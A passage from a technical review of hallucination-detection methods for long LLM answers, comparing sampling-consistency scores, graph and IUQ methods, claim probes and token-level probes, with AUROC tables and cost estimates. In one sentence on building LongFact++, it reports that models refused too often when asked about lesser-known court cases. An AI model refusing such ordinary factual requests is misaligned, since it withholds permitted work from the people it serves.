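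closeness(s) = (m + 2(|S| − 1)) / Σᵥ dist(s, v)

Here m is the number of answers, |S| is the number of distinct claims, and dist(s, v) is the number of edges on the shortest path from s to another node v. If every answer supports a claim, that claim gets the maximum score of 1.

Suppose three answers contain four claims. Answers 1 and 2 share claim A, and answers 2 and 3 share claim D. Claims B and C each appear in only one answer, B in answer 2 and C in answer 1. But answer 2 shares a claim with both of the others, so B scores 9/15, or 0.60, while C scores 9/19, or 0.47. The method treats a claim as more trustworthy if it comes from an answer that otherwise agrees with the rest. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the graph scores raised the area under the precision-recall curve by an average of 6.8% relative to existing methods.

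### An example with ten samples

Suppose a model writes a short biography of Albert Einstein and we sample ten more. The counts in this table are invented, and each output of the entailment model is a clear yes or no.

| Claim | True? | Samples that support it | Silent | Contradict it | Entailment | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein was born in Ulm | Yes | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
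| Einstein taught in Geneva for a year | No | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Einstein failed mathematics at school | No | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If we flag every claim with an entailment score below 0.5, we catch the error about Geneva. The same claim has a non-contradiction score of 0.9, so we would miss the error using that score, because the seven samples that don't mention Geneva count in the claim's favor. But entailment would also flag a true but minor detail that most biographies leave out.

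The claim about mathematics is a popular myth, yet it passes with the best score in the table. Sampling more answers won't help, because a model that learned the myth will keep repeating it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low uncertainty no longer indicates accuracy when a model has learned much more false than true material about a subject. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim to detect only confabulations, which they define as "arbitrary and incorrect generations" and describe as a subset of hallucinations.

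### How the four approaches compare

Bouchard and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, because they tested all four families on the same answers. They used five models and two sets of prompts, one asking for biographies of 500 people and the other for facts about 400 topics (chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains). For each prompt, they generated one answer to check and ten samples.

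They also tested stated confidence, which takes much less computation. The model reads a claim and chooses one of six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". The table gives the AUROC for finding false claims, first on biographies and then on the science and geography topics.

| Model | Claim against sampled answers | Graph | Questions from claims | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
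| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.63 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.63 |

The simplest method, which compares each claim with the sampled answers, reached 0.67 to 0.79 and was never more than 0.01 behind the best scorer. The graph scores led in seven of the ten cases, but the table slightly overstates their advantage because it shows the best of five graph scores for each case, and which score was best varied. For the simple method, plain entailment was the best of the three measures of support in all ten cases. A claim's absence from the other answers therefore seems to be evidence against it, which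 a measure loses if it ignores answers that don't mention the claim.

Matching sentences didn't help much either. At sentence level, the best scorer of any family reached only 0.57 to 0.72.

An AUROC of 0.67 to 0.72 on the science topics is modest, possibly in part because of the labels. A language model graded each claim against one Wikipedia article and counted it as wrong if the article didn't contain it. A true fact that the article omits is therefore labeled an error, even if all ten samples repeat it. The choice of topics may also have lowered the score. Bouchard and colleagues picked those with the longest Wikipedia articles, so a detector had less to gain from telling famous subjects from obscure ones.

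On biographies, sampling worked worst for the strongest models. Of the five models, GPT-4o had the highest claim accuracy and the lowest AUROC. GPT-4 likewise had the weakest correlation in Zhang and colleagues' test. This could mean that more accurate models repeat a larger share of their errors across samples. The science topics don't show the same pattern, and newer models have since overtaken all of these, so it is unclear how well sampling works on the best models of late 2026.

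Most of the improvement from sampling comes from the first few samples. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC of the simple method by about 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five added less than 0.01. Manakul and colleagues found much the same with GPT-3, where cutting the samples from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation for passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

Choosing a threshold is harder than these results suggest. Bouchard and colleagues took the best threshold from one set of prompts, applied it to the other, and concluded that thresholds transfer well. They measured how well the methods identified correct claims using F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On the Llama-4 biographies, the F1 of the simple method fell from 0.840 with its own threshold to 0.812 with the borrowed one. But 68.6% of those claims were correct, so accepting every claim would give an F1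 of 2 × 0.686 / 1.686, or about 0.81, which means that by this measure the borrowed threshold was no better than using no detector. Anyone who uses such a score should probably set the threshold on labeled examples from their own subject.

### Why questions about single claims fail

Questions built from claims scored only 0.56 to 0.65, usually lower than stated confidence scored, although they need far more computation. Bouchard and colleagues explain the problem using the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The model can therefore give five different answers that are all true, which makes the entropy high even though the claim is correct. Asking "Who worked as an actor?" instead would allow thousands of correct answers, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only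 one but includes it in the question.

The full sentence from the biography lists all five professions, so "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" is a fair question about it. This helps explain why questions built from sentences mostly did better than questions built from claims, although sentences are otherwise harder to judge. Farquhar and colleagues also split answers into larger pieces, each containing several atomic claims, and got better results. The failure is therefore better evidence about the size of the pieces than about semantic entropy itself.

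Bouchard and colleagues' version has a further weakness because it compares the new answers only with each other. If the biography gives Curie's birthplace as Kraków and all the new answers give Warsaw, the new answers agree perfectly, so the false claim gets a high score.

### Sampling against token probabilities

Bouchard and colleagues tested token probabilities only on whole answers, not on single claims. They correlated each answer's average score with the share of its claims that were correct. On biographies, the simple sampling method had correlations of 0.73 and 0.69 for the two Gemini models, while the average token probability had 0.03 for both. For GPT-4o the gap was much smaller, with 0.56 for sampling and 0.47 for token probability. On the science topics, sampling had no advantage for the GPT models. Both methods had 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, and token probability was slightly ahead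 for GPT-4o, with 0.27 against 0.23 for sampling. The advantage of sampling on whole answers therefore depends a lot on the model and the subject.

The evidence is stronger for single claims. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, compared several detectors on biographies and on LongFact topics. For five open models they could read the token probabilities and match them to the tokens behind each claim. These are the average AUROCs over those five models:

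| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy in the claim | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity (average surprisal, rescaled) | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Share of five sampled answers that support the claim | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Only the detector changes here, and the sampling score leads by nearly 0.2 on both sets, a gap large enough to be hard to dismiss. However, the study used only 50 topics from each set, and claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together, so its thousands of claims provide much less evidence than the same number of independent claims would. Fan and colleagues also didn't include a trained probe, so the result shows that sampling beats token uncertainty but leaves open whether it beats other methods that read from a single position.

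### Errors that build on earlier ones

A long answer can start with a mistake and then stay consistent with it. In an example from Fan and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B described Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, as an Irish architect and invented a firm, a tower and two awards for him. All 11 claims in the biography were false. But three of the five sampled answers also called him an architect, so the first claim had support of 0.6 and would pass a threshold of 0.5.

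When Fan and colleagues asked the model separately about Byrne's profession, it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification (IUQ), uses such answers to correct the support score:

1. For each claim, the model writes up to three questions that the claim answers.
2. The model answers each question three times, without seeing the biography.
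3. The model estimates how far these answers contradict the claim and the ones before it, from 0 to 1. One minus the average is the claim's faithfulness, F.
4. A weight W carries low faithfulness forward to later claims, with an effect that fades with distance.
5. The method combines W with the share of sampled answers that support the claim, so that a claim with low faithfulness, or one that closely follows such claims, counts as more doubtful.

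The weight for claim i is:

W(cᵢ) = Σⱼ (1 − F(cⱼ)) e^(−λ(i − j)), summing over j = 1 to i

For "Rory Byrne is an architect", the model rated the contradictions at 0.5, 1 and 1, so F = 1 − 2.5/3 ≈ 0.17. This low score casts doubt on the claim and on the invented career that follows.

Asking for contradictions avoids much of the trouble with Katherine Ryan, because "comedian" doesn't contradict "actor". But it can also miss invented facts. When the model was asked which award Byrne had received, it named other architecture prizes and judged them largely compatible with the invented one. The invented claim still had a fairly high faithfulness score of 0.72. Only its low support of 0.2 in the other samples marked it as doubtful, so the method needs both scores.

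Over six models, IUQ had an average AUROC of 0.864 on biographies, against 0.833 for support alone. On LongFact it had 0.740 against 0.723. To check their explanation, Fan and colleagues ran a version that looks for contradictions with later claims instead of earlier ones. Later claims can't have caused an error in the claim being checked. This version averaged about 0.846 on biographies and 0.731 on LongFact, so about half of the gain seems to come from asking separate questions and the rest from looking at what the model had already written. Carrying doubt forward to later claims contributed little. On four of the models, removing that step lowered the average by 0.007 on biographies and 0.005 on LongFact.

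IUQ is an improvement, but a small one given that it uses 47% more tokens than the graph approach. It also can't catch a shared misconception, because the model will give the same wrong answer when asked a separate question.

### Removing the doubtful claims

A detector's scores can also be used to edit the answer. Jiang and colleagues delete every claim that scores below a threshold and have a language model write a new answer from the rest. Bouchard and colleagues tested this on the Gemini-2.5-Flash biographies. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the share that were correct from 0.72 to about 0.90.

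The edit can remove more true claims than false ones. An average biography from this model had 22 claims, about 16 true and 6 false. If the edit keeps 11 claims and 90% of them are correct, the new text has about 10 true claims and 1 false one, so the edit has removed about 6 true claims and 5 false ones. Most of the true claims it removed were probably less familiar details that a reader might have wanted. A deleted claim may also have qualified one that stays, such as an exception to a piece of medical advice.

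Bouchard and colleagues warn that the edited text sounds more confident and no longer shows readers where the model was unsure, which may lead them to trust the errors that remain. Those errors include the shared misconceptions, which had the best scores. Their software therefore also returns the original answer with a score for every claim. For most readers, marking the doubtful claims seems better than deleting them.

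Zhang and colleagues instead used their scores to withhold whole answers, leaving the others unchanged. When GPT-3.5 refused the 15% of questions with the highest uncertainty, the average accuracy of its biographies rose from 68% to 75%.

### What sampling costs

Sampling checks require extra computation to generate more text with language models and to make the comparisons. The figures below come from applying Bouchard and colleagues' formulas to an answer with 25 claims in five sentences, with ten samples, or six short answers to each question.

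| Method | Additional model outputs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence against sampled answers | 10 | 50 |
| Matched sentences | 10 | 250 |
| Claim against sampled answers | 11 | 250 |
| Graph | about 31 | about 750 |
| Questions from claims | 176 | 125 |

For an answer with 25 claims, the simple method needs ten samples, one output to split the answer into claims, and 10 × 25 = 250 comparisons, one for each claim against each sample. If each sample also had 25 claims, matching each claim in the answer with every claim in every sample would take 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 comparisons, so Bouchard and colleagues left that method out. The graph method needs more outputs than the simple method because a language model has to split every sample into claims and merge the lists.

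With a small entailment model, 250 comparisons take little compute. On one Nvidia T4 graphics card, they took roughly 20 seconds per answer, or about 2.5 hours for a whole set of prompts, not counting the time to generate the samples. Using five samples would halve the number of comparisons with almost no loss of accuracy.

When a large language model makes the comparisons, checking the answers can take far more tokens than sampling them. In Fan and colleagues' study, the five sampled answers on a topic took about 1,300 tokens, but checking which answers supported which claims took about 136,000. The total was so high because the study scored all five answers, which contained about 100 claims per topic, and each check repeated the full text of an answer. Even scoring a single answer would take about 20 times as many tokens as generating the samples. Either way, the user has to wait until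 the answer is complete, whereas token probabilities are available while the model is still writing.

### Reasoning models and stated confidence

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so each further sample takes much more computation. Further samples might also add less, because a single run may already compare several alternatives. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this with three open models on 17 sets of questions in mathematics, science and the humanities.

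They sampled K answers to each question and took the most common one. Agreement is the share of samples that gave this answer. Stated confidence is the number that the model reports with its answer, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer. The combined score is the average of the two:

combined = 0.5 × agreement + 0.5 × stated confidence

| Score (AUROC) | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
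|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 2 samples | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples with the combined score beat a single stated confidence by 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in the other two groups. They also beat eight samples of either signal alone. Some of the gain comes from the second sample, but most comes from combining the signals, since stated confidence with two samples is still 0.108 behind the combined score in mathematics. The combination probably helps partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves many questions tied, and stated confidence breaks the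 ties. The exact weights hardly matter as long as both signals count.

On average, agreement alone did worse than stated confidence in all three groups, though it did better on law and on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The average result is the reverse of Bouchard and colleagues' finding, in which support from sampled answers clearly beat stated confidence on every model and both sets of prompts.

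Del and colleagues scored only final answers, not claims within a longer text. Most of these answers were a choice from a list or a number, so the software could count agreement by checking whether two answers were the same. Bouchard and colleagues scored claims within longer texts, but they tested support and stated confidence separately. Combining the two measures on long answers would require only one short extra reply per claim, and the gains on final answers make it well worth testing.

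## Probes on claims extracted from the answer

Sampling checks need several more answers from the model, but a probe can score the claims in a single one. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, split an answer into atomic claims, feed each claim back into a language model and apply a small classifier to one hidden state per claim. The procedure has five steps:

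1. The generator, which is the model under test, writes one answer of up to 512 tokens.
2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It also records which stretch of the answer each claim came from.
3. A reader model processes the rewritten claim. This can be the generator itself or a smaller model.
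4. The software takes the hidden state h of the claim's last token at one chosen layer.
5. The probe turns h into a probability p that the claim is true, and the software colors the matching stretch of the answer from red to green.

In one example, a biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin falsely called him a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The probe gave the rewritten claim a probability of 0.48.

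The coloring is less exact than the scores. If two claims share a token, the software assigns it to the claim that came first. In "born in Warsaw in 1867", the word "born" would show only the score for the Warsaw claim, even if the date is the doubtful part.

### Training the probe

To get training data, Han and colleagues had each model write on 25 to 75 LongFact topics, which gave 1,500 to 4,500 claims per model. An automatic checker then searched for evidence on each claim and assigned a label y of 1 if the claim was supported and 0 if it was not. This cost about $6.60 per 1,000 claims, two thirds of it for search queries, so labeling the 3,374 claims from Llama-3.1-8B cost about $22.

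One version is a linear probe, fitted by logistic regression. Training looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimize:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

ℓ(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The loss ℓ is largest for confident mistakes. If the probe gives a claim a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the claim is true and 2.30 when it is false. The other term penalizes large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. A limit like this is necessary because a hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B contains more numbers than there were training claims, so an unrestricted probe could probably fit every training label without learning anything general.

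The other version, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of 1,000 small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. It can use combinations of numbers that a weighted sum misses, but it did only marginally better. Giving the probe five neighboring layers instead of one made no significant difference.

### One token for each claim

Probing extracted claims is still a single-token method, because the probe reads only the last token of each text it scores. But for an answer with 25 claims, it returns 25 scores, each from a short text about one fact, whereas a probe on the last token of the full answer returns only one score for the whole answer.

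The rewriting also turns long text into the kind that last-token probes work best on. Marks and Tegmark found the truth signal for a short statement at its last word and period. Every rewritten claim also ends in punctuation, and Han and colleagues think this uniform format partly explains why a linear probe is enough. With Llama-3.1-8B, the validation AUROC was 0.80 for the last token, 0.77 for the one before it and 0.55 for the first. The low score for the first token is expected, because the reader model has usually processed only the start of a name by then.

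The reader model is given the claim without the rest of the answer, so its hidden state reflects how it processes a finished statement, not what happened inside the generator during writing. The reader can therefore be a different model from the generator. On claims from Llama-3.1-405B, probes on the 8B and 70B models scored 0.767 and 0.773, slightly above the 0.758 for the 405B model itself. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) likewise found that a smaller outside model could match or beat the generator at locating the first token of an error. For whole responses based on supplied documents, *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reported that leaving a generator out of the training data lowered AUROC by about 0.02.

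The alternative is to score each claim in place in the original answer. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, do this with a small trained network attached to the generator. According to *Gaokerena* (2026), a paper on Persian medical models, the network takes attention maps and token probabilities as input. Training labels each token of a false claim 1 and each token of a supported claim 0, and ignores tokens outside any claim. Scoring claims in place avoids the second reading but requires access to the generator's internals. It also requires matching every claim to its exact tokens, and *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes claim splitting for disrupting that match.

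Han and colleagues did not compare their probe with one that reads the same claims in the original answer, so it is unclear how much of their probe's accuracy comes from rewriting the claims.

### Accuracy and cost

Han and colleagues tested the probes on biographies of 30 people, a different kind of text from the LongFact answers used in training. These are the AUROCs:

| Reader model | Its own biographies | GPT-4o-mini's biographies |
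|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.736 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.745 | 0.691 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.758 | 0.708 |

Larger models did better in both columns, but the gain on their own biographies is only 0.03 for a model 135 times the size. The rows also differ in more than size, since the 405B model's probe had 4,469 training claims and the 3B model's had 1,531, and in the first column the text differed for each model. The second column uses the same text for every model, so its larger gain is better evidence that size helps.

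However, the pattern did not hold on older, hand-labeled biographies. On ChatGPT's claims, the 8B model's probe reached 0.698 and the 70B model's reached 0.650. On claims from Perplexity AI, a search-based assistant, the figures were 0.628 and 0.605.

For most models, the probe outperformed semantic entropy, P(True) and a prompt that asks the generator to check each claim. It roughly matched the best graph-based sampling scores with up to 100 times less compute. For P(True), Han and colleagues first had the generator produce several alternative answers for the prompt, so the results provide little evidence about how the probe compares with the version that skips this step and uses less compute.

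The saving is in scoring the claims. GPT-4o-mini still has to split and rewrite the answer, which Han and colleagues call a computational bottleneck.

The test set for Llama-3.1-8B had 1,732 claims about only 30 people. These claims aren't independent, so the reported margins of about 0.01 may be too narrow. Some of the AUROC may also come from distinguishing familiar people from obscure ones.

The validation results show some sign of this. Han and colleagues pooled the claims from all topics before splitting them, so claims about the same person could land in both the training and the validation part. A probe trained on biographies had an AUROC of 0.86 in validation but only 0.71 on LongFact. For a probe trained on LongFact, the AUROC fell less, from 0.80 in validation to 0.75 on biographies. Training on LongFact's varied topics therefore seems to produce a probe that depends less on who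 or what the text is about.

### Discarding the claims with low scores

Han and colleagues describe most of the probes as well calibrated, with the probe for Llama-3.2-3B as the exception. As evidence, they plot the share of claims that are true after the software discards those with the lowest scores. With nothing discarded, 71% of the 70B model's claims were true, compared with 54% for the 8B model and 34% for the 3B model. This share rose steadily for the larger models as the software discarded more claims. For the 3B model, the probe beat "random guessing" only after the software had discarded more than 70% of the claims.

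This plot shows how well the probe ranks claims, not whether its scores are calibrated. Squaring every score would turn 0.8 into 0.64 but leave the plot unchanged. The result supports using the probe to choose which claims to keep, but not reading its scores as probabilities.

The 3B result may also reflect the model's errors more than the quality of its probe. If "random guessing" means 50% accuracy, the 3B model starts far below that. If the software keeps the best 30% of claims and half of those are true, it keeps 45% of all true claims and 23% of all false ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of just under 0.7. If discarding 70% of the claims had not improved accuracy, the AUROC could be at most about 0.55, which contradicts the 0.73 in the table. So the probe probably ranked the claims reasonably well, but the model made so many errors that a user would have to discard most of the text.

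### Training on short answers instead

Labeled short answers are much easier to get than labeled claims from long text. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, tested whether probes trained on short answers still work on claims. They first compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven sets of short questions, changing one design choice at a time.

When the training and test questions came from the same set, a linear probe on hidden states was hard to beat. More complex classifiers added little and generally transferred worse. Probes reached most of their accuracy with 128 to 256 labeled examples. Asking the model for one sentence of reasoning before its answer usually worsened the probe's performance, although longer reasoning helped for Gemma-3-12B on math problems.

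On science questions, probes trained on labels from a language model had the highest AUROC. Those labels agreed with a human on 94% of answers, compared with about 55% for labels based on word overlap with the reference answer.

A change of task reversed the ranking of the inputs. The table shows AUROCs for four of them:

| Input to the probe | Same question set (average of five models) | New set, same kind of task (Qwen-3-8B) | New kind of task (Qwen-3-8B) |
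|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state of the last token, last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The lookback ratio measures how much attention the model pays to the prompt relative to its own earlier output. Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden state differs between layers, and the third is the average token entropy. With so few numbers, a probe has less opportunity to learn patterns specific to one question set. The advantage over hidden states on new tasks was smaller and less consistent with Gemma.

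Srey and colleagues then trained probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven sets and applied them to claims from open-ended text. Three models wrote up to 512 tokens each about people, artworks, books, cities and other subjects. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on 256 claims from one set of biographies. The AUROCs below are averages over eight other sets of text, including a second set of biographies.

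| Score | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe, trained on short answers | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Last-token probe, trained on biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Internal variance probe, trained on short answers | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average token entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

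The last-token probe lost most of its accuracy when it was applied to claims instead of short answers. The internal-variance probe held up better with Qwen and Llama, but token entropy is one of its three inputs, and it never beat entropy alone. Srey and colleagues present the pretrained probes as a practical starting point when no labeled long text is available. Judging by these averages, though, token entropy would work about as well and needs no training.

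The last-token probe did better on the biographies that supplied its 256 training claims. It scored 0.78 for Qwen and 0.74 for Gemma, compared with 0.67 and 0.69 for entropy. For Llama, it scored lower than entropy, 0.66 to 0.76.

These results are much worse than Han and colleagues', even for Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies used. Differences between the probes could explain this. Srey and colleagues' probes read the last layer, while the best layer for this model in Han and colleagues' study was the 14th of 32. Srey and colleagues also trained on short answers or on 256 claims of one type, whereas Han and colleagues used thousands of claims about varied topics. The low figures are therefore stronger evidence against such limited training data than against claim probes in general.

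Some of the drop may also come from the test data. The language model that labeled the claims had reference text for the first set of biographies but not for the other eight sets. Errors were also rare in some sets. Of the 637 claims Gemma made about books, 95% counted as correct, which leaves only about 29 errors for calculating an AUROC.

### Errors in splitting the answer

The hand check by Bouchard and colleagues, which found almost no misstated claims, is among the more favorable results. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) used language models to judge three extraction methods. On biographies, at least 99% of each method's claims were faithful to the text. On LongFact answers, which contain more abstract material, the share ranged from 91% to 99%.

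Missed claims are a bigger problem for a detector than unfaithful ones. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) tested extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Of the claims produced by the SAFE pipeline's extractor, 96.6% were faithful to the answer, but they covered only 87% of the checkable pieces of information. The probe gives no score to the missing 13%. If it catches 70% of the errors in the extracted claims, and errors are equally common in the missing parts, it catches only 61% of all errors.

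Another choice is how finely to split the answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. Splitting off the date and the exclusion leaves a population figure that may be wrong without them. If everything stays in one claim, a single wrong detail makes the whole claim false. The error can also go unnoticed. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker accepted statements with several parts when it had evidence for only some of them.

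Two of the extractors in Liu and colleagues' comparison produced 5,198 and 10,686 claims from the same 200 answers, so a claim-level AUROC depends on the extractor as well as the probe. Liu and colleagues also found that a language model given the evidence judged short claims somewhat better whole than split into pieces.

### Claims without their context

A claim can be faithful to the answer but omit context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence that calls a man named Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. An extractor could reduce this to "Miller has been described as an architect", which a fact-checker might confirm with an article about a different Miller who designs buildings.

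To measure how often such losses matter, they added the missing context to each claim, searched for evidence again and compared the verdicts. For SAFE's extractor, the verdict changed for about 13% of claims, though some of these changes may come from the new search results rather than the added context. A probe has no search results to make up for a vague claim, so if the rewriting leaves out which Miller the answer meant, the reader model has no other information to identify the person.

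Han and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe treats claims as independent. In the false biography of Rory Byrne, for example, doubt about his profession should have lowered the scores for the invented firm and awards, but the probe can't use doubt about one claim to adjust the score of another.

Reading a claim in isolation may also have an advantage. Once a model has mistakenly written "Irish architect", an architecture award becomes a likely continuation, but a reader model that sees only the claim about the award isn't influenced by the earlier mistake. Nobody has tested which effect is larger for claim probes, though a test could give the reader model the same claims with and without the preceding text.

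### Labels from an automatic checker

The probe learns to predict the checker's verdict, which is not always correct and depends partly on the source the checker searches. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search and compared the number of claims in each category. The two versions' counts had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims but 0.82 for unsupported ones, so the labels seem less stable for the claims a detector is supposed to find.

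Labeling mistakes also distort the test. Let a be the share of claims labeled false that really are false, and b the share of claims labeled true that really are true. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the probe's scores, then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

Suppose 75 of 100 claims are true, and the checker rejects all 25 false claims but also a tenth of the true ones, because it finds no evidence for them. It then labels 32.5 claims false on average, so a = 25/32.5 ≈ 0.77 and b = 1. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.75 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.69.

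However, the checker's mistakes may well be related to the probe's scores. Obscure facts are hard to find in a search, and a reader model is also likely to be uncertain about them. If the checker rejects a true but obscure claim and the probe gives it a low score, the test counts this as a success, which makes the probe look better than it is.

The training labels came from an automatic checker, so the biographies with human labels are a useful check. On biographies written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.732, almost the same as its 0.736 on automatically labeled text. This shows that the probe learned more than the checker's labeling patterns, though its lower scores on ChatGPT and Perplexity AI show that the result varies with the generator.

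## Probes that score each token as the answer is written

A claim probe can run only after the model has finished its answer and a second model has split it into claims. Obeso and colleagues wanted to flag errors while the model is still writing, so they scored the answer's tokens rather than extracted claims. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because a label for an entity also applies to each of its tokens.

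### Labels for names, dates and citations

To train such a probe, the researchers needed long answers that mix true and false details. The 2,280 LongFact prompts often produced vague text, so they wrote a set about ten times as large, LongFact++. Most of its prompts are questions about 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. The rest ask for biographies, texts with references, and the background of landmark American court cases, since the models refused too often when asked about less famous cases. Every prompt ends with a request for as many specific details as possible.

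Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, then searched the web and labeled the entities in each answer as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels count as hallucinations. To be labeled supported, an entity must be real and also correct in its sentence.

The labeled entities make up only about a tenth of an answer. According to *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the released data contain about 9,700 answers for each of two Llama models, with a median of 13 or 14 labeled spans in an answer of roughly 700 tokens. The median span is five tokens long.

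Obeso and colleagues checked the labels in several ways. In one check, a human annotator searched the web for 50 of the entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample was small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%.

For a larger check, the researchers had a language model reword Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors in them, such as altered dates and misattributed quotes. The labeling pipeline found 729 of these errors, or 80.6%. It also rejected 15.8% of the entities it marked in unaltered text. Claude labeled every marked span that contained a planted error as false, so it missed errors only where it had marked nothing. The test of the probes scores only marked spans, so it doesn't measure how well the probes find errors that Claude overlooked.

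The researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 test answers. Against the new labels, the AUROC of the Llama-3.1-8B probe rose from 0.910 to 0.923, so the probe had not just learned the first annotator's habits. But both annotators are Claude models that search the same web, so they may well get the same facts wrong.

### The highest score in each span

The simplest version of the detector is a linear probe on a late layer, about 95% of the way through the model. It applies the same weights to the hidden state of every token i, which gives each token its own probability pᵢ. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe takes about 8,000 multiplications per token and generating the token takes several million times as many, so the score is available almost as soon as the token is.

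Each pᵢ comes from one hidden state, but this is not a single-token method. A probe on the last token reads a position that somebody has chosen in advance. Here a trained classifier scores every position, and the score of an entity is the highest score in its span s:

score(s) = max pᵢ, taking the maximum over all tokens i in s

Orgad and colleagues found that probes work best on the tokens that determine whether an answer is right, but they needed another model to locate those tokens. Their position can vary from the first token of an entity to the last. Taking the maximum token score within a span removes the need to locate the deciding token there.

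Training follows the same idea. A labeled span is often longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, and a probe that has to give "born" a high score learns something misleading. The loss therefore has two parts:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ ℓ(yₛ, max pᵢ)

The function ℓ is the same as for the claim probe, except that y is now 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The first sum runs over all tokens. Tokens outside the labeled entities have a label of 0 and a weight aᵢ of 1. Tokens inside them have a weight of 10, so that the many ordinary words don't outweigh the few names. The second sum runs over the labeled entities and uses only the highest score in each. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first gets feedback on every token and later only on the highest-scoring token in each entity.

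Suppose the three tokens of an entity score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The span loss depends only on the highest score. If the entity is false, the span loss is 0.11, while the average loss over the tokens is 1.57. If the entity is true, the span loss is 2.30, because one high score is enough to cause a false alarm.

Using the maximum token score makes false alarms more likely on long spans, because each additional token is another chance for a stray high score. If each token of a correct entity had an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold, the probe would wrongly flag 10% of five-token spans and 23% of thirteen-token spans. Training on the maximum counteracts this, since a correct span has a low loss only if all its tokens score low.

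### Adapters, and what they do to the model

A linear probe can use only what the model already computes. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained a second version with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices that adjust the model's own weights:

W′ = W + BA

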